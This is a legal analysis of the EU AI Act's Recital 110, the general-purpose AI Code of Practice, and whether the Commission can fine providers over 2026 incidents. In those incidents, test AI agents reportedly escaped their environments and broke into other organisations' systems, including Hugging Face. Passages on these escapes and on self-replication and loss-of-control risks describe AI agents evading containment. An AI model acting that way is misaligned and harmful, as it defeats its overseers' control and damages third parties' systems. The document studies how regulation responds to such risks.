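| Major accidents | In part (CBRN accidents) | Example in Appendix 1.1 |
| Disruption of critical sectors | In part (cyberattacks) | Example in Appendix 1.1 |
| Harm to public health and safety | In part (mainly CBRN) | Two of the five types in Appendix 1.1 |
| Harm to democratic processes | In part (manipulation) | Example in Appendix 1.1 |
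| Harm to public and economic security | In part (CBRN, cyberattacks) | Public security is a type in Appendix 1.1, economic security an example |
| Illegal, false or discriminatory content | In part (manipulation) | Examples in Appendix 1.1, with "hateful" instead of "discriminatory" |
| Intentional misuse | In part (CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation) | Number and motives of malicious actors, in Appendix 1.3 |
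| Unintended control problems | Yes (loss of control) | Misalignment with human intent, in Appendix 1.3 |
| CBRN risks | Yes | Capability in Appendix 1.3 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes, for large-scale attacks | Capability in Appendix 1.3 |
| Interaction and tool use | In part (cyberattacks, loss of control) | Using tools and controlling physical systems, in Appendix 1.3 |
| Self-replication and training other models | In part (loss of control) | Self-replication is a capability in Appendix 1.3 |
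| Harmful bias and discrimination | Barely (manipulation that exploits protected characteristics) | Example in Appendix 1.1; discriminatory bias in Appendix 1.3 |
| Disinformation | In part (manipulation) | False content in Appendix 1.1; misinformation in Appendix 1.3 |
| Harm to privacy | If identified | Example in Appendix 1.1 |
| Chain reaction | If identified | Contributing characteristic in Appendix 1.2 |

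The Code of Practice covers every risk the recital lists, but gives some far more weight than others. Control problems, CBRN risks and cyber capabilities, which follow misuse at the start of the recital's third sentence, became specified risks. Bias and privacy risks, which come later in the same sentence, are mostly left for signatories to identify. The recital doesn't justify this ranking, so it must rest on the definition of systemic risk or on practical considerations in drafting.

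Signatories treat a systemic risk in much the same way however they identified it. They must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they normally define levels of risk by the model's capabilities. For risks outside the four, they may use other criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. This exception makes sense for discrimination, because a model does not become unfair at one identifiable level of capability.

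The decisive step is therefore the third in Measure 2.1, where the signatory decides what counts as systemic. Hacker and colleagues call the result a "fundamental rights gap" and doubt that providers or the AI Office will take this indirect route seriously. Their concern is reasonable because the company that would pay for the extra tests also makes the first decision about whether it needs them.

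A signatory whose image model could produce non-consensual intimate images has to consider them in its search for risks. It might then argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because older and weaker models also produce such images, as Hacker and colleagues confirm. The AI Office could reply that the newer model makes the images much more convincing or much easier to produce in large numbers. The Code does not clearly settle this dispute, so the two sides would have to argue about Article 3(65).

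### What signing the Code changes

According to the chapter's recitals, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". The chapter's glossary also states that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation.

Following the Code is also not "conclusive evidence" that a provider complies with the Act. Parliament and Council confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that following a code creates no presumption of conformity, so Hacker and colleagues overstate the Code's effect when they write that signatories benefit from one. The European Commission promises signatories only less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way.

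The negotiators in the 2025 dispute were wrong if they meant that the Code could make a legal duty voluntary, because a signatory that ignored a discrimination risk meeting the definition could still breach Article 55. For the same reason, a provider can't treat the four specified risks as a complete list. The AI Office can't use Appendix 1.4 to prove that harmful manipulation is a systemic risk for a company that never signed. It would have to show this from the definition, using Recital 110 as far as it helps.

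Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. It must still comply with Article 55 for any model in the regulated class, but has to find and justify its own method of identifying systemic risks.

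In their June 2026 conference paper, Hacker and colleagues still analysed the July 2025 text and called the compromise provisional. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code for the whole EU, so the Commission can now turn the four specified risks into rules for every provider only by adopting common rules under Article 56(9).

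## Using the recital in enforcement: incidents before release, and fines

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had left the test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents match two of the concerns in Recital 110: problems of control and offensive cyber capabilities. But the AI Act exempts much pre-release testing, so lawyers disagree about whether the European Commission can act on the incidents, let alone impose a fine.

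### The incidents and the Commission's response

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach of its systems on 16 July. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents had caused the breach during an internal test. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI had not released. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's later technical report gave the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

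Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, also affecting three companies.

By late September the Commission had responded by sending AI providers formal requests for information about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts who advise on the Act, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

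Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

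On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" to its requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

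The Commission's two descriptions of its legal position do not quite match. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. But an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

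The two statements are compatible if the Commission believes that the duties exist during testing but plans to enforce them only after an escape. If the official instead meant that the escape itself creates the duties, that reading is much harder to support from the Act.

### What "entire lifecycle" can prove

The Commission's first statement resembles the second sentence of Recital 110, under which systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model". An argument from the recital would run as follows:

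1. Systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle.
2. The lifecycle includes testing before release.
3. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks.
4. Providers must therefore assess and mitigate the systemic risks that arise during testing before release.

The summer's incidents showed that the first premise is true. The second rests on the Commission's guidelines, since the Act does not define "lifecycle". Under the guidelines, the lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", according to a passage quoted by the news site PPC Land. The provider's later development work, which would include testing, is part of the same lifecycle.

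The argument fails at its third premise. Article 55 imposes the duty only on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and only where the Act applies. The recital describes when risks can arise, while the Commission's statement concerns when duties apply, so the fact that a risk can arise before release does not show that the duty already applies then.

Recital 110's reference to the model's lifecycle adds little for the Commission, because Article 55(1)(b), which is binding, already covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". Recital 114 is also more relevant than Recital 110 because it concerns duties. It calls for measures "along the entire model's lifecycle" and for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Neither recital can override an exemption in an article.

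Three provisions contain such exemptions:

- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model those models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems if their developers made them "specifically" for scientific research and use them for that "sole purpose".
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system is on the market or in service.

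Article 2(6) is the least likely to protect a commercial AI company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" limit it to models built and used only for science. Recital 25 supports this reading because it treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo also compares the Act with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research that develops a product. A model built to study deception in a laboratory might qualify, but a company testing the cyber capabilities of a future product would struggle to show that science is its only purpose.

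Pistillo accepts that the chemicals comparison has limits, because some pure science is done on a very large scale and EU data protection law interprets "scientific research" broadly. Even without the comparison, the words "specifically" and "sole" keep the exemption narrow. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) raise harder questions, and the answers depend on whether the model was already on the market.

### The best case that the Act applies

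The Commission's strongest case concerns a model already on the market. Both exemptions cover only the time before a model goes on the market, so they do not apply to later tests. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If it was available in the EU, Article 55(1)(b) required OpenAI to assess the risks that might stem from its "use". That word does not exclude use by the provider itself.

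OpenAI could reply that the version under test differed from the version on sale, for example in its safeguards. The Commission could answer that its guidelines treat further development by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, not as a new model. A court need not accept that approach, but it is sensible, because otherwise a company could leave the Act's scope by changing a setting before each test.

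The case is less secure for a model that the company releases later, but Article 52(1), which is binding, supports it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company can know this before training ends, and so before the model can be on the market. The legislature therefore seems to have accepted that some duties for these models begin before release.

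Recital 114 supports the same conclusion for risk assessment, since it calls for evaluation before a model's first release. The Commission could argue that a provider must have a complete risk assessment at launch, including the risks that arose during development. It could then penalise a provider that launched a model after an escape without examining what the escape revealed. On this argument, the infringement would be the inadequate assessment, not the escape itself.

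The Commission must rely on Recital 97 when a model never leaves the company. Under that recital, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that companies usually do this when they use their best models internally, because a model needs software and permissions to be useful. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

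Recital 97 then makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil reads this to mean that internal use is generally outside the Act, but only if both conditions hold. Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines list some internal use as an example of placing a model on the market. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so the exception appears not to apply to them.

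In the case of the summer's incidents, the Commission could argue that an internal research model is essential to the company's products because it helps to build the commercial models. It could add that breaking into an organisation's systems may expose personal data and so affect people's rights. The second argument is weaker, because it would mean that an accident could place a model on the market, and so bring it under the Act, even though nobody had offered it to anyone.

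There is also a policy reason for a broad reading. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that systemic risk comes from a model's underlying capabilities and may emerge during training. If the Act did not cover unreleased models, it would leave out the most capable ones when the fewest outsiders can examine them.

### The best case that it does not

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing. He has a strong textual argument, because Article 2(8) exempts "any" testing before release and makes no exception for tests that go wrong.

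The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An escape from a closed test does not fit this exception, although the Commission could point out that the agents did reach the real world. Article 3(57) defines testing in real world conditions as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The exception even helps the companies, since it shows that the legislature considered tests that affect the outside world and regulated only the deliberate ones.

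The rule on the Act's scope supports the same conclusion. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose AI *models* it mentions only placing on the market. Under Article 3(11), a company can put a system into service by using it itself, but only if that use is "in the Union". The natural inference is that the legislature deliberately left internal use of models outside the scope.

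Pistillo replies that, under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available if it supplies the model for "use on the Union market" as part of its commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. On this reading, a company's own business use might count. But he admits that this is not the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". If the wording does not allow this reading, Recital 97 cannot justify it, because a recital cannot extend a provision.

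The official's theory about escapes has a similar weakness. A "significant impact on the Union market" is part of the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) but does not determine which models the Act covers. The break-in at Hugging Face may have affected the market, but it did not supply anyone with OpenAI's model. Euronews reported that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which is a reason why regulation would be useful but does not identify an article that provides it.

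Other laws would still cover such incidents under a narrow reading. Article 2(8) requires exempt testing to comply with other EU law, national laws prohibit hacking, and victims can sue. A legislature can also regulate internal use expressly, as California did in its 2025 law on frontier AI. Pistillo notes that this law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models.

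The table separates the steps in the Commission's case by their legal basis.

| Step | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The exemptions end once a model is on the market | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) | Strong |
| Providers must assess risks from development and use | Article 55(1)(b) | Strong |
| Some duties begin before release | Article 52(1), with support from Recital 114 | Arguable |
| A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run | The Commission's guidelines | Reasonable, but not binding |
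| Internal use can place a model on the market | Mainly Recital 97 and the guidelines | Weak for a model used only in the laboratory |
| An escape brings an exempt model within the Act | No article or recital | Very weak |
| Systemic risks can arise before release | Recital 110 and Article 55(1)(b) | Strong, but does not show that the duties already apply |

The Commission can therefore build a good case on the articles for a released model, and a plausible one for a model released later. It would have to rely mostly on recitals for a model that the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

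A recital could still legitimately help interpret Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for research" before release but leaves unclear whether the exclusion applies if staff also use the model for the company's ordinary business. Recital 97 describes the exclusion as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A court could adopt that reading without contradicting the article, since "used for research" can mean "used only for research". A company that used an unreleased model to run its internal software could then lose the exclusion, although the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

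Recital 110 would help the Commission once it had established that the Act applied. The recital lists problems of control, which supports treating an escape as a possible systemic risk. Hugging Face's position in the value chain also supports this, since a breach there could affect many developers who build on its files. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly claim to be unfamiliar with these risks, because both signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess loss of control and cyber offence.

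The recital has almost no role in another possible charge, failure to report. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), and the Act defines that term separately from systemic risk. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed that breach to the AI Office, but according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier incident, in May, involving the software repository RubyGems.

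### What a fine requires

The Commission has to meet a higher standard when it imposes a fine. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing people for conduct that was not an offence when it took place, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. The article refers to criminal offences, but the Court of Justice has also applied the principle to the Commission's fines on companies. The more general principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations.

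The basic rule, which the Court stated in *Könecke* (1984), is that even a non-criminal penalty needs a "clear and unambiguous legal basis". The authorities had released a German meat company's deposit and later demanded an equal sum as a penalty. No provision authorised this penalty, so they could not collect it.

That rule does not require the law to spell out every case in advance. *AC-Treuhand* (2015) concerned a Swiss consultancy that the Commission had fined EUR 348,000 for helping producers of plastic additives run cartels. The consultancy organised meetings and kept records but did not sell additives. It argued that nobody could have foreseen that the ban on anti-competitive agreements would apply to a mere adviser. Advocate General Wahl would have annulled the fines.

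The Court upheld the fines, even though no EU court had yet ruled on a consultancy in this position. It held that judges may clarify a broad rule gradually, provided that the result was reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. Foreseeability depends partly on who has to follow the rule, and the Court expects professionals to take special care and get legal advice.

After *AC-Treuhand*, a provider cannot escape a fine just because Article 3(65) is vague or no court has interpreted it. The largest AI companies employ many lawyers and helped draft the Code. But the Court was interpreting a binding ban in that case, and the judgment does not allow the Commission to punish a company for ignoring a text that imposes no obligation.

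Another difficulty is that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, before the Commission could impose fines. The duty to assess systemic risks already existed, but Article 101, which provides for the fines, applied only from 2 August. A provider fined for the July events alone could therefore object that no such penalty applied at the time.

The Commission could answer that companies had known the text of Article 101 since 2024, but that shows only that the fines were foreseeable. Article 49 also requires that they were applicable. The Commission would be safer charging a company with a failure that continued after 2 August, such as leaving an inadequate risk assessment in place. It could also fine a company for giving misleading answers to its formal requests for information, without having to prove anything about systemic risk.

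### Could a provider be fined for ignoring a risk named only in the recital?

Suppose a provider sells a powerful model in the EU and has not signed the Code. In September 2026 it tests whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, but never considers whether the model could copy itself to outside servers. Self-replication appears in Recital 110 but in none of the Act's articles.

If the AI Office could show only that the provider had ignored an item in the recital, a fine would be unlawful. The result changes if it can prove a breach of Article 55. It would need to establish several things:

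1. The model is on the EU market and belongs to the class that Article 55 regulates.
2. There is a realistic way in which self-replication by this model could cause serious harm.
3. That risk meets every condition in Article 3(65), including the link to high-impact capabilities.
4. The risk was a possible one for this model, judging by what the provider knew or should have found out.
5. The provider did not assess it, either by name or as part of a wider assessment of loss of control.
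6. The provider acted intentionally or negligently, as Article 101 requires.

On the third and fourth points, the AI Office would need realistic tests in which the model gets past obstacles that stop older models, not just proof that it can copy a file on command.

Recital 110 helps the AI Office most in proving negligence. The legislature published the recital together with the Act, so a careful provider would have read it and asked whether self-replication mattered for its model. A provider that never asked would find it hard to claim that the risk was unforeseeable. A provider would be in a much better position if it had run a realistic test for self-replication and explained in writing why it saw no systemic risk. It might still be wrong about the law, but a reasonable mistake about an undefined word such as "specific" is weaker evidence of negligence than never asking.

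The provider might also defend itself with the guidelines on which the European Commission bases its enforcement. In the cartel case *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes such rules and cannot depart from them without a good reason. A provider that followed the guidelines closely could therefore object if the Commission fined it under a stricter reading. The unnamed official's remark to Euronews would not protect it in the same way, because only precise assurances from an authorised source can create a legitimate expectation.

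The Commission has more freedom to prevent harm than to punish a company. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The concern must still be about systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, but the Commission does not have to prove negligence. A court could more easily accept a broad reading of that definition, supported by Recital 110, in such a case than in one about a fine.

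### The recital in the Commission's reasons

Under Article 296 TFEU and Article 41 of the Charter, the Commission must explain its decisions clearly enough for the company to understand why it lost and for a court to check the reasoning. The explanation may cite Recital 110, but it matters where in the reasoning the recital appears.

The following explanation would be bad because it treats the recital as the rule and omits the Act's definition of systemic risk: "Self-replication is a systemic risk under Recital 110. The provider did not assess it and therefore infringed the Act."

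A well-reasoned Commission decision would begin with the duty in Article 55(1)(b), apply the conditions in Article 3(65) to the evidence about the model, and only then add: "Recital 110 confirms that the legislature regarded self-replication as relevant to systemic risk." The decision would still stand without that last sentence. Checking whether a decision stands without the recital is a useful test, but a little too strict. Where Article 3(65) is ambiguous, the Commission may also use the recital to choose between two meanings that the words allow, provided it explains why the article's wording and purpose support its choice.

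The provider could challenge a fine in the General Court under Article 263 TFEU. It would have two months from notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The provider could make several arguments:

- The Act did not apply, because the conduct was exempt testing.
- The Commission misinterpreted Article 3(65), or used the recital to replace one of its conditions.
- The evidence does not show that the model posed the risk.
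- The provider could not reasonably have foreseen the Commission's interpretation.
- The Commission did not give adequate reasons.
- The fine is disproportionate.

A provider that challenges only what the Commission's decision says about Recital 110 would usually fail. If the articles adequately support the decision, the court will not annul it over a mistaken sentence about the recital. The provider has to show that the remaining reasoning is also wrong or that the decision depends on the recital.

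The court decides the meaning of Article 3(65) for itself. It may give the Commission limited latitude on difficult technical questions, such as how likely a model is to escape. In *KME* (2011), a copper-tube cartel case, the Court of Justice held that judges reviewing a fine may not rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid examining the law and facts in depth. The AI Office would therefore need to produce its test results and explain its methods.

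A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, although the provider can ask the court to suspend it. OpenAI or Anthropic normally could not go to court just because the Commission had opened a formal investigation. In *IBM* (1981), the Court held that a company could not challenge the opening of competition proceedings or the Commission's statement of objections, because these were only steps towards a decision. If the same approach applies to the AI Act, the EU courts may not rule on the testing exemption until the Commission adopts a final decision, unless a national court refers the question first.
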